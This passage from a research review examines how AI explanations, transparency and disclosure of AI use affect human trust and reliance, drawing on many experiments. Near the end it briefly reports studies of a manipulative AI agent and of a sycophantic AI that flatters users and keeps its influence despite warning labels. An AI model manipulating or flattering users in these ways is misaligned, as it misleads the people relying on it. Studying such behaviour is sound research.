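The placebic explanations also had some content. One was that people would get the best result by following the recommendation because the algorithm had calculated it. This doesn't explain how the algorithm works, but it is a claim about the quality of its advice. Some of the trust may have come from this claim rather than from the explanation being phrased as a reason.

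People reject some poor explanations. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested explanations for an image classifier. When the explanations made little sense to people, participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, even though they had seen how it performed. Results may differ between studies because some explanations are easier to check than others. Anyone can see the problem when a system identifies a dog and points to the grass as its reason, but a vague sentence about an algorithm contains nothing that a user can recognise as wrong.

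Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with placebic ones, and not only with no explanation. That would divide the total gain in two:

total gain = (placebic − none) + (real − placebic)

An explanation can affect trust both because users see something that looks like an explanation and because of its content. A study that compares only real explanations with none, as most of the studies in Nunes and Jannach's tally did for trust, can measure the total effect but cannot separate the two.

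### Accuracy as a rival influence

People can also decide whether to trust a system by watching how often it is right. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) compared the effects of accuracy and explanations in one experiment, with 286 people in the analysis.

Participants decided whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, then judged the same tweets again with the help of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It gave no explanation or highlighted four words in each tweet. In one version, these were the words that had most influenced its decision, which made the explanation faithful. In another, they were random. Afterwards, participants completed a 19-item trust questionnaire. These are the average scores, from 1 to 5:

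| Accuracy of the classifier | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. Without explanations, trust was a full point higher for the most accurate classifier than for the least accurate. Explanations did not raise average trust at any level of accuracy. Random-word explanations reduced trust in the classifier that was 76% accurate, and both kinds of explanation reduced trust in the one that was 97% accurate.

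Accuracy also affected how participants judged other qualities. Papenmeier and colleagues made the 3% classifier by training the 97% one on reversed labels, so it nearly always gave the opposite answer. Anyone who noticed this pattern could have predicted the 3% classifier as well as the 97% one, but participants rated it as less predictable.

The experiment favored accuracy because participants had already judged every tweet themselves and could easily notice when the classifier disagreed with them. A patient who receives a computer-generated diagnosis usually cannot check it this way, and an explanation might matter more when people cannot judge accuracy directly. The explanations were also very basic, since highlighting a word does not show why it made the tweet seem offensive.

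In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) varied how confident a model was in its predictions, how accurate people were told it was, and how accurate it proved to be. Stated and observed accuracy both generally affected people's trust in the model and willingness to follow it more than its confidence did, especially after they had seen it perform. This fits the art recommender study, in which confidence ratings had no clear effect on trust.

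Trust can also depend on who made the system. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Cech and Wagner of an app that showed residents of a district in Vienna their carbon footprints. Participants appreciated the detailed account of how the app calculated the figures, but this account did not greatly affect their experience or their intention to use the app. They trusted the app largely because they believed researchers, not a for-profit company, had made it.

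These other influences help explain why the average correlation is small. Someone who has watched a system work for months, or who has firm views about its maker, may have little reason to change their mind when given an explanation.

### How the answer depends on the measure

Researchers may measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system, asking whether they intend to use it, or observing whether they follow its advice. Following advice is strictly reliance, but some researchers call it "demonstrated" or "observed" trust. An explanation can affect one measure without affecting the others.

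In Cramer and colleagues' experiment, people's trust ratings correlated strongly (0.81) with their intention to use the system, which they rated on the same questionnaire. The ratings correlated less with whether people chose the system over the catalogue (0.45) and with how many recommended artworks they selected (0.36). Some participants said they trusted the system but still preferred to choose art themselves. Cramer and colleagues suggested that in such cases researchers might learn more by measuring people's willingness to delegate a task.

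Papenmeier and colleagues found a more direct conflict between two measures of trust: a questionnaire, and how often people abandoned a correct judgement to follow the classifier's wrong one. With the 97% classifier, people who saw no explanation reported the most trust but switched to the wrong answer in 6% of the possible cases. People who saw faithful explanations reported less trust but switched in 36% of cases.

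That reversal rests on little data. The 97% classifier made at most one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, so each participant had at most one chance to follow a wrong prediction. With about 32 people in each group, the difference between 36% and 6% is roughly nine people. Papenmeier and colleagues describe the measure as ambiguous and highly variable. It also counts only harmful reliance, so it doesn't measure whether explanations help people rely on a system only when it is right.

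In Eiband and colleagues' experiment, participants' choices were consistent with their ratings. For lunch, the app recommended a salad, which the mother disliked. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four out of ten did in each of the other groups. The four who chose it after placebic explanations said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, which the app had promised.

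Other experiments have given mixed results on whether explanations change people's intentions and behaviour. Most of the experiments reviewed by Reinhard and colleagues found that explanations increased acceptance of AI advice, but some found no clear change. In one experiment, explanations that helped people understand causes increased their intention to use a system, but another experiment did not confirm such an effect.

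Papers do not even name their measures consistently. *Show me the evidence* reports that people with higher "trust" scores were more likely to follow the system's advice and less likely to use the underlying evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation of 0.26 between the scale and the use of explanations, but interprets the scale as a measure of "subjective reliance". A reviewer who searched only for studies of trust might find the result in the first paper and miss it in the second.

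The effect of an explanation on trust can depend as much on its form as on how trust is measured. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations and measured trust by whether people relied on the AI. For a loan, a point explanation might say that an income of $50,000 would have led to approval, while an interval explanation might say that any income from $50,000 to $70,000 would have. Only interval explanations significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and only when participants could see all the features of the case. When key features were hidden, participants in every group, including those who received no explanation, followed the AI in most cases.

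## When does transparency lower trust?

Explanations seem to raise trust slightly on average, but they lower it for some people and in some settings. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested whether the effect depends on how a person feels about the result being explained.

### Learners who got lower grades than they expected

The idea came from a university class in which different teaching assistants graded different students' homework. Students with harsh graders complained. The instructor's promise to correct the grades statistically comforted the students, but they became upset again when they saw their original and corrected grades.

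Kizilcec recreated these stages in an online course where learners graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the results. The analysis covered 103 learners, who each received one of three messages at random:

- **Low transparency (39 people):** the final grade, described only as the grade from their peers.
- **Medium transparency (34 people):** the grade, with an explanation that a statistical procedure had adjusted it for easy or harsh graders and for how accurately they graded.
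- **High transparency (30 people):** the same explanation, plus the grade from each peer and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

Learners then answered four questions, which Kizilcec averaged into a trust score from 0 to 6. They had also graded their own essays. If their own grade was more than 2 points above the one they received, he counted their expectations as violated. These are the average trust scores:

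| Transparency | Lower grade than expected | Other learners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 |

In Kizilcec's account, people who get the grade they expected have little reason to study the explanation, but disappointed people want to know why. Learning about the procedure reassures them because they can accept a bad result if they think the process was fair, but the individual grades then draw their attention back to the result. Kizilcec also considers the simpler possibility that the extra numbers confused people. Learners said they understood the grading better with the medium message than with the full one.

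### How strong is the evidence?

Transparency had no significant effect on trust across all learners (*p* = 0.42). Kizilcec's argument depends on the difference in trust between disappointed learners and the rest, which varied significantly with the level of transparency (*p* = 0.035).

That difference was 1.18 points smaller with the medium message than with the low one. Trust was 0.70 points higher among disappointed learners and 0.48 points lower among those whose expectations were met. Kizilcec concludes that transparency did not affect the latter group, but the groups were too small to rule out a loss of trust.

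He also reports no direct test of whether disappointed learners trusted the system more with one message than with another. His statistics suggest that about half of the learners were disappointed, so each of their averages probably rests on 15 to 20 people. On that assumption, a rough calculation gives these differences and 95% confidence intervals:

- **From low to medium transparency:** +0.70 (−0.1 to 1.5)
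- **From medium to high transparency:** −0.95 (−1.8 to −0.1)

The reassuring effect of the medium message could therefore be due to chance. The evidence that the individual grades undid it is only slightly stronger.

The trust score is also a problem because it partly measures perceived transparency. It averages the answers to four questions, one of which was about how well learners understood the grading. That answer alone would have to rise by 2.8 points to produce the whole 0.70 increase in the score, so better understanding probably explains only part of the increase. The other three questions were about whether the grading was fair, whether it was accurate, and whether learners trusted their peers to grade fairly, but none was about whether they trusted the algorithm.

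The medium message may also have reassured people without informing them. Few learners can have understood its reference to "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", but it made clear that the procedure corrected for harsh graders. A placebic message that only promised a fair adjustment might have worked as well.

### A follow-up with an emotion detector

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *What Are You Hiding?*, also studied violated expectations. They asked 41 people to write about a recent emotional experience while a program estimated how positive or negative the text was. Everyone saw a meter with the overall estimate, and some also saw each word highlighted in a colour that showed how it affected the estimate.

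People then rated the program's accuracy from 1 to 7. Springer and Whittaker compared these ratings with the mismatch between how positive people considered their own writing and how positive they thought the program had rated it. Their results fit this equation:

perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74*m* − 1.41*h* + 1.06*mh*

Here *m* is the mismatch in points on a seven-point scale, and *h* is 1 for people who saw the highlighting and 0 for everyone else. The highlighting therefore changed perceived accuracy by −1.41 + 1.06*m* points. It lowered perceived accuracy by 1.41 points when the program's estimate matched the person's own, but raised it when the mismatch was greater than 1.33 points. Springer and Whittaker may have swapped two of the coefficients, since the standard errors and *p*-values fit the opposite order, but correcting this would only move the threshold to about 1.6 points.

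Both experiments suggest that transparency is more helpful to people who dislike a result than to people who are content with it. But Springer and Whittaker analysed perceived accuracy, not trust. Without highlighting, people with no mismatch already gave ratings close to the maximum of 7, so highlighting could lower their ratings but hardly raise them.

The same researchers offer an explanation in a larger paper about the program, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018). They found that people who already had an idea of how the program worked tended to fixate on the flaws that the highlighting revealed. The highlighting helped people who had no such idea.

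### Explanations that reveal a weakness

Violated expectations help predict who will gain or lose trust, but not what about an explanation lowers trust. One possible cause is that the explanation reveals a real weakness in the system.

In 2011, Lim and Dey studied two applications that inferred a user's situation, one from location and one from sound, and varied how certain the applications were. Explanations improved people's impressions of highly certain applications but harmed them when an application behaved appropriately while showing that it was uncertain. Springer and Whittaker cite the experiment as evidence that transparency can make people question a system even when it is correct.

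Whether this loss of trust looks like a mistake depends on which cases researchers examine. Suppose a phone silences itself whenever it is 55% certain that its owner is in a meeting. If that figure is accurate, the phone will be right about 55 times out of 100. If researchers examine only those 55 cases, every doubt looks like an error. But the owner cannot tell in advance when the phone will be right, so doubt is reasonable across all 100.

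### Explanations that contradict the user

An explanation can also lower trust by giving a reason that the user rejects. One user of the emotion detector complained, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green," the colour for positive words. Springer and Whittaker singled out this user, among others, for calling the program inaccurate even though its overall estimate was close to the user's own. If the program had shown only the meter, without highlighting words, the user would not have seen the disagreement.

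The complaint was reasonable, because Springer and Whittaker had trained the program on texts by 164 other people, so it had learned what words mean to people in general. It could get one text about an unhappy family right because other words in it were negative, but get the next one wrong. In other cases the user may be mistaken. A doctor might distrust a correct diagnosis because the program relied on a symptom that she wrongly considers irrelevant.

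Explanations can also contradict one another. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that a system may explain two similar cases very differently, which people may take as proof that it is unfair, even if both explanations are faithful. They also cite studies in which the disagreement problem described earlier confused users and lowered their trust.

### Explanations that give too much information

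Too much detail might lower trust by tiring or confusing people. In the apartment-price experiment described earlier, information overload seemed to cause a different kind of harm by making people miss an error.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, varied how much news readers learned about the use of AI in writing an article. ChatGPT had lightly edited some of the articles and largely written others. The 34 people in the analysis first read four articles without any disclosure. Some then read articles with a one-line disclosure, while the rest saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, stated that humans had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. These are the average trust scores, out of 15:

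| Type of article | No disclosure | One line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Lifestyle | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |

Trust fell only when the disclosure paragraph accompanied lifestyle articles. Prajod and colleagues suggest that detailed disclosures may overload readers, and some participants complained about the length. But political articles carried the same paragraphs without a loss of trust, so overload cannot be the whole explanation. The paragraph also gave readers more information to object to, so to isolate overload, researchers would need to give everyone the same facts and vary only the number of words.

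About two thirds of participants preferred the paragraph to the single line, because they considered it more transparent. Readers may therefore not prefer the version that makes them trust an article most.

### Explanations that reveal something unwelcome

People can lose trust in a system that works as its designers intended if they learn something about it that they dislike. The review site Yelp uses an algorithm to move reviews that it classifies as unreliable to a separate page. But users who wrote those reviews still see them in the normal place when they are logged in.

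In *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms*, Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2019) built a tool that revealed Yelp's review filtering and showed it to 15 Yelp users, nine of whom had written at least one review that Yelp had filtered. Some participants said they intended to leave the site because they now considered it deceptive. Others planned to write reviews to suit the algorithm, which could make the filter less useful.

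People seem to have objected more consistently to Yelp hiding its filter than to the filter itself. Eslami and colleagues counted opinions in the interviews and in forum posts by 242 users. They found that 33 people questioned whether Yelp should have a filter and 32 defended it, while 24 objected to Yelp hiding the filter's existence and nobody defended that. Yelp might have lost less trust by telling users about the filter from the start.

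### When people disclose that they used AI

People can also be transparent about having used AI, which may affect how much others trust them rather than the system. If a professor tells students that AI graded their essays, that doesn't explain how the AI determined the grades. Students may trust the professor less even if they think the AI grades accurately.

Schilke and Reimann (2025) examined how disclosing AI use affects trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% when a firm disclosed AI use in its advertisements and by 20% when graphic designers disclosed it to clients. Gentler wording, such as a statement that a human had checked the work, did not prevent the loss. Trust fell further when someone else exposed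 the AI use.

These results give people who want to be trusted a reason to hide their use of AI, even though the people who depend on their work would prefer to know. If disclosure lowers trust by 16% and exposure lowers it by 30% (an invented figure), someone who hides their use of AI will lose less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 16/30, or about 53%.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosing the use of AI makes a person's work seem less legitimate, meaning less in keeping with social norms. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse company and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. People who learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 among people who saw no mention of AI. The first group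 also rated his working practices as less typical and him as less committed to his job and less authentic.

Schilke and Reimann propose that people first notice that the behaviour is unusual and then question the person's commitment and sincerity. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot establish this order, because they measured these impressions without varying them separately. A dismissal letter is also a task where people may especially expect personal attention. In another part of the research, a manager disclosed that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 54 of 130 people had no concerns about whether the disclosure was socially appropriate.

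It is also unclear how much of the loss of trust comes from the disclosure itself. In the warehouse experiment, people who saw no disclosure did not know that the director had used AI, and they might have trusted him just as little if they had found out another way. However, according to the published summary of the 13 earlier experiments (OBHDP, 2025), the loss occurred whether or not people knew about the AI involvement.

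### Do later studies find the same loss?

Several later studies find similar losses, though not all of them measure trust in a person. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it. The loss persisted despite several attempts to reduce it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which labelling a text's creator as an AI user made the creator seem less qualified but did not change how much people trusted the quality of the text.

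*Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that experiments on news also found losses of trust, while an advertising study found both positive and negative effects. It notes that all of this evidence comes from the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

Disclosure did not lower trust in every study. The one-line disclosures that Prajod and colleagues tested had no such effect. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which disclosure increased the trustworthiness of research abstracts. Without disclosure, readers speculated about whether AI had written the text. But abstracts written entirely by a language model still scored lowest for trust and quality.

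Readers' suspicions might explain some of the disagreement. Let *s* be how likely readers think it is that someone used AI before that person discloses anything. Let *P* be the trust they would withdraw if they were certain, and *h* the trust that the person gains by being honest. Then

change in trust after disclosure = *h* − (1 − *s*)*P*

With *P* = 1 and *h* = 0.2, disclosure lowers trust by 0.5 points if readers had thought AI use was 30% likely, but raises it by 0.1 points if they had thought it 90% likely. On this account, disclosure would lower trust less as people came to assume that everyone uses AI. Schilke and Reimann also expect the loss to shrink as AI use becomes routine, but their reason is that it will no longer seem unusual.

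The 2025 experiments found that disclosure lowered trust even when people already knew about the AI use. The formula cannot explain this, because *s* is 1 in that case and disclosure should not lower trust. Disclosure may draw attention to something people knew but had not been thinking about.

### When is a fall in trust a success?

Lower trust is a good result if people trusted a system too much and the explanation brought their trust closer to what the system deserved. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes the tactics of a manipulative AI agent. People who used the interface rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among people who did not. The lower rating was more accurate because the agent was manipulating them.

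But distrust can spread to systems that have given no cause for it. By the end of the experiment, both groups trusted AI in general less. Asking only about AI in general would not have shown whether people had become better at judging this agent or just more suspicious of all AI.

A justified fall in trust may also fail to protect people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to flatter and agree with its users. Labels that warned of the sycophancy lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to want to use the system again, but they did not reduce the system's influence.

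To judge whether a fall in trust is a success, researchers need to measure more than trust:

- **How trustworthy the system is**, using evidence that does not depend on users' opinions, such as its error rate.
- **What people believed beforehand**, to show whether they trusted it too much or too little.
- **What they learned**, to show whether their trust fell because they understood the system better.
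- **What they did**, with separate results for correct and incorrect outputs.

They should also specify whom or what people trust. A reader can lose trust in a journalist, a newspaper or the AI that the journalist used, and the loss may be justified for one but not for another.

Kizilcec's experiment shows why the system's trustworthiness matters. He cites earlier research in which algorithms that adjusted for graders' bias and reliability improved the accuracy of peer grades by 30%. So his algorithm may have deserved the trust it lost among disappointed learners when they saw the individual grades. But it could still have graded some of their essays unfairly. If an instructor had also graded every essay, Kizilcec could have separated learners whose grades were too low from those who had overrated their own work. Losing trust would have been reasonable for the first group, but for the second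 it would have meant that a more transparent message had made people distrust an accurate grade.

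## Do explanations lead people to trust a system only when it is right?

Kizilcec did not know which grades were accurate. But researchers can choose questions with known answers and record whether people follow a system when it is right and override it when it is wrong. In most such experiments, explanations lead people to follow right advice more often but don't help them reject wrong advice, and sometimes make them less likely to reject it. The main exceptions are explanations that make the advice easier to check.

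### Why more trust is not always better

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time, while a person working alone is right 65% of the time. If the person trusts the AI completely, they will be right 75% of the time. But if the two make mistakes independently, at least one of them is right in

1 − 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 91%

of cases. A person who always knew whose answer to use would therefore do much better than one who always accepted the AI's. Researchers speak of complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. More trust can bring this person up to the AI's level, but to go beyond it they must override the AI in the right places.

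Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that much earlier research tried to maximise how much advice people accepted, often assuming the advice was perfect. They give the example of a doctor who would have found a cancer without help but misses it because of wrong advice from an AI.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by having people answer each question twice, before and after they see the AI's advice. They then calculate two rates:

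- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to right advice after a wrong first answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong.

Both rates leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the advice. If a doctor and a program both diagnose flu, the doctor's final diagnosis of flu does not show whether she relied on the program or on herself.

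Suppose a person answers 100 questions with advice from an AI. On 50 of them, the person's first answer is wrong and the AI's advice is right. On the other 50, the reverse is true.

| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 20 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Followed the AI | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
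| Correct final answers | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Explanations raise relative AI reliance from 80% to 90% and lower relative self-reliance from 40% to 30%. People follow the AI ten more times but give no more correct answers. The AI's wrong advice leads them to abandon 35 answers they originally had right, up from 30. A company that wanted people to accept its advice would call the explanations a success, but they would not help a user who wanted better decisions.

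As with persuasive explanations, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the advice is right. The total stays the same here only because the two kinds of question are equally common. With 80 questions on which only the AI starts out right and 20 on which only the person does, the same behaviour would produce 80 × 0.1 − 20 × 0.1 = 6 more correct answers, or 6 fewer if the numbers were reversed. An experiment can therefore find that explanations improve or harm decisions because of the questions the researchers selected.

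Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to answer first may change how they treat the advice. Researchers also have not settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main approaches and reports that there is little research on whether they are valid across fields. The terms vary too. When someone rejects correct advice, some researchers call it "under-reliance" and others call it "incorrect self-reliance" or "detrimental self-reliance".

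### Do explanations improve both measures?

Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations with 199 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers had selected the reviews to include many of the AI's errors, so it was wrong about half the reviews. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced each verdict.

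| Measure | Verdict only | With highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The increase in relative AI reliance was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05), and the small fall in relative self-reliance was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that alone would also have reduced relative self-reliance significantly. But their experiment was too small to support that conclusion. A rough calculation from their statistics gives a 95% confidence interval of −10 to +5 percentage points for the change in relative self-reliance, so it could have fallen about as much as relative AI reliance rose.

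The highlighting did not affect how much people said they trusted the AI. But people who reported more trust were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, and less likely to keep their own right answer when the AI was wrong. They reported their trust after judging all the reviews, so this correlation does not show that trust caused the behavior. Still, we would expect this pattern if trust makes people more willing to follow any advice, good or bad.

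*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, a 2024 experiment, found a clearer drawback to explanations that show people examples. When the AI's advice was right, people who saw examples switched to it more often than people who saw which features had influenced the AI. But when the advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points.

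Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a pattern close to the invented example, except that the AI was right more often. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants did not answer before seeing the advice, so the results cover all right and wrong advice, including advice that participants would have agreed with anyway. Written explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which they overrode wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a significant change. The effect on accuracy was about

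0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 percentage points

This gain was statistically significant, but it came from following the AI more often, not from telling its right and wrong advice apart.

In a study by Mishra and colleagues, an AI gave advice that combined an assessment of a car's photographs with one of its specifications. Some participants saw the two assessments separately, which made the system more transparent. People then followed right advice more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). Their behaviour changed only when the two assessments agreed. People seem to have taken agreement as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed.

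In this experiment, transparency mainly persuaded people to follow the AI. Because the AI was usually right, the separate assessments raised people's accuracy by about 2 points, which was not significant. Their accuracy would have fallen if they had reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 55% of the time.

### What happens when people are as good as the AI?

Explanations can appear to improve people's judgement when they only lead people to agree more often with an AI that is more accurate than they are. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies reporting a benefit had mostly used an AI much more accurate than its users. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made those people follow the AI more would have improved their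 results, and they would have done better still by accepting every verdict.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. They learned the correct answer after each question. For the reviews, they earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right. The AI was right 84% of the time, so copying it would not have earned them that bonus.

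When people saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence, they judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either did alone, which is called complementary performance. Adding an explanation did not improve their performance. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, accuracy on the beer reviews was 88%, not significantly different from 89%.

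That average combined two opposing effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed them and learned to depend on the AI less.

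They also tried explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. When the AI was confident, it explained only its own answer, and when it was unsure, it also gave the case for an alternative. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped, but their final answers were no more accurate. On the logic questions, 63% of people who saw these explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. This is another case in which satisfaction rose but effectiveness did not.

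### Why knowing when to doubt an AI may not be enough

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether people can learn when to doubt an AI's answer. Participants used facts such as age and occupation to predict whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right 75% of the time and participants about 65%.

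In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw how likely each AI prediction was to be right, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10". They used the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to use it slightly less when its confidence was below 60%. Participants without this information used it about equally often at every confidence level. Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration, although they measured reliance.

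Better calibration did not make people's decisions more accurate. The AI was least certain about the cases that people also found hardest, and people were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. Suppose an AI is right in 55% of its least certain cases and a person is right in 52% of them. The person has good reason to doubt the AI, but replacing its answers with their own would slightly lower accuracy. To benefit from knowing when an AI may be wrong, people also need information that the AI lacks.

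A second experiment replaced the confidence figures with bar charts showing how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. People did not rely on the AI more when it was confident, and their accuracy did not improve. But Zhang and colleagues compared only nine people who saw the charts with two other groups of nine, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found no improvement when people saw the AI's prediction first and the explanation afterward. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the prediction and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation, even though they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Their confidence rose during the experiment. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so this too is weak evidence that explanations have no effect.

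### Do visible models help people notice large errors?

In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting a large error by the model, unless a note pointed out the apartment's strange layout. The experiments also tested whether people followed the model when it was roughly right.

In the first experiment, people who saw a simple two-feature formula said they were slightly more confident in the model, but for ten ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-feature model. People would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results for ordinary apartments and for the large error.

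In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that a model existed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then calculated how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Showing people the simple formula did not significantly change their weight of advice. This time, people who saw a formula were no worse than others at correcting large errors.

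Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who had already studied each apartment were more likely to notice an odd layout. Another possible reason is that, in the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the formula guessed more accurately, so when the model was far too high, their high guess may have pulled up their own estimate. The guessing step cannot be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment dropped it and the harm from the visible formula still returned when there was no note.

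### Can transparency help people judge a system as a whole?

People may find it easier to judge how good a system is overall than to spot its individual mistakes. In *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence*, Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the experiment with the Rijksmuseum's art recommender to test whether people who thought the system understood their taste were right.

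The recommender kept a profile of each person's interests, such as Rembrandt or still lifes. The researchers compared each profile with the reasons the person gave for liking their six favourite artworks. They measured recall, the share of a person's stated interests that appeared in the profile, and precision, the share of profile entries that matched those interests. If someone named 8 interests and 2 of the 21 entries in their profile matched, recall would be 2/8 = 0.25 and precision 2/21 ≈ 0.10.

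Among the 17 people with a "why" link, those whose profiles had higher recall tended to consider the system more competent, with a correlation of 0.52. Among the 22 people with no explanation, the correlation was 0.04. Average perceived competence did not differ significantly between the groups. Transparency may therefore have made people's opinions more accurate without making them more favourable.

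The evidence is suggestive at best. In a rough test, the difference between the two correlations has a *p* of about 0.13, and perceived competence was not significantly related to precision in any group. Precision was also lower among people with the "why" link. They may have rated artworks differently once they saw how the system used their ratings, but the explanations did not help them improve their profiles.

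### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that overreliance, which means following a system when it is wrong, depends on how people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Some other researchers have blamed fixed habits of human thought. In five studies, a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance, and explanations reduced it in some conditions.

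A simplified version of this argument is that people check an answer when

chance that the AI is wrong × benefit of catching the mistake > effort of checking

Suppose an AI that solves mazes is wrong 20% of the time, and a participant earns 50 cents for catching a mistake. Checking is worth 10 cents on average. If the participant would have to solve a large maze to check the answer, and values that effort at 30 cents, they will accept the answer without checking. If the AI draws its route and following the line takes only 5 cents' worth of effort, they will check it and notice any wall the line crosses. A page of text describing the same route might take as long to check as solving the maze, in which case it would not help.

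This could explain why explanations had so little effect in several of the other experiments. Highlighting a word in a hotel review shows what influenced the AI, but readers who don't know how fake reviews differ from real ones can't use the highlight to check the AI's answer. A chart of the facts behind an income prediction has the same limitation. These explanations describe how the system reached its answer without giving people an easy way to check it, so transparency and effectiveness may require different content.

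The maze studies are evidence that overreliance is not inevitable, but answers to a maze are unusually easy to check, because anyone can recognise a correct route when shown one. Few people can check a medical diagnosis or a forecast of someone's income so easily, even with a clear explanation.

### The price of making people think

Designers can also reduce overreliance by requiring people to think before they accept an answer, as Buçinca and colleagues did in their experiment on nutrition advice. But participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

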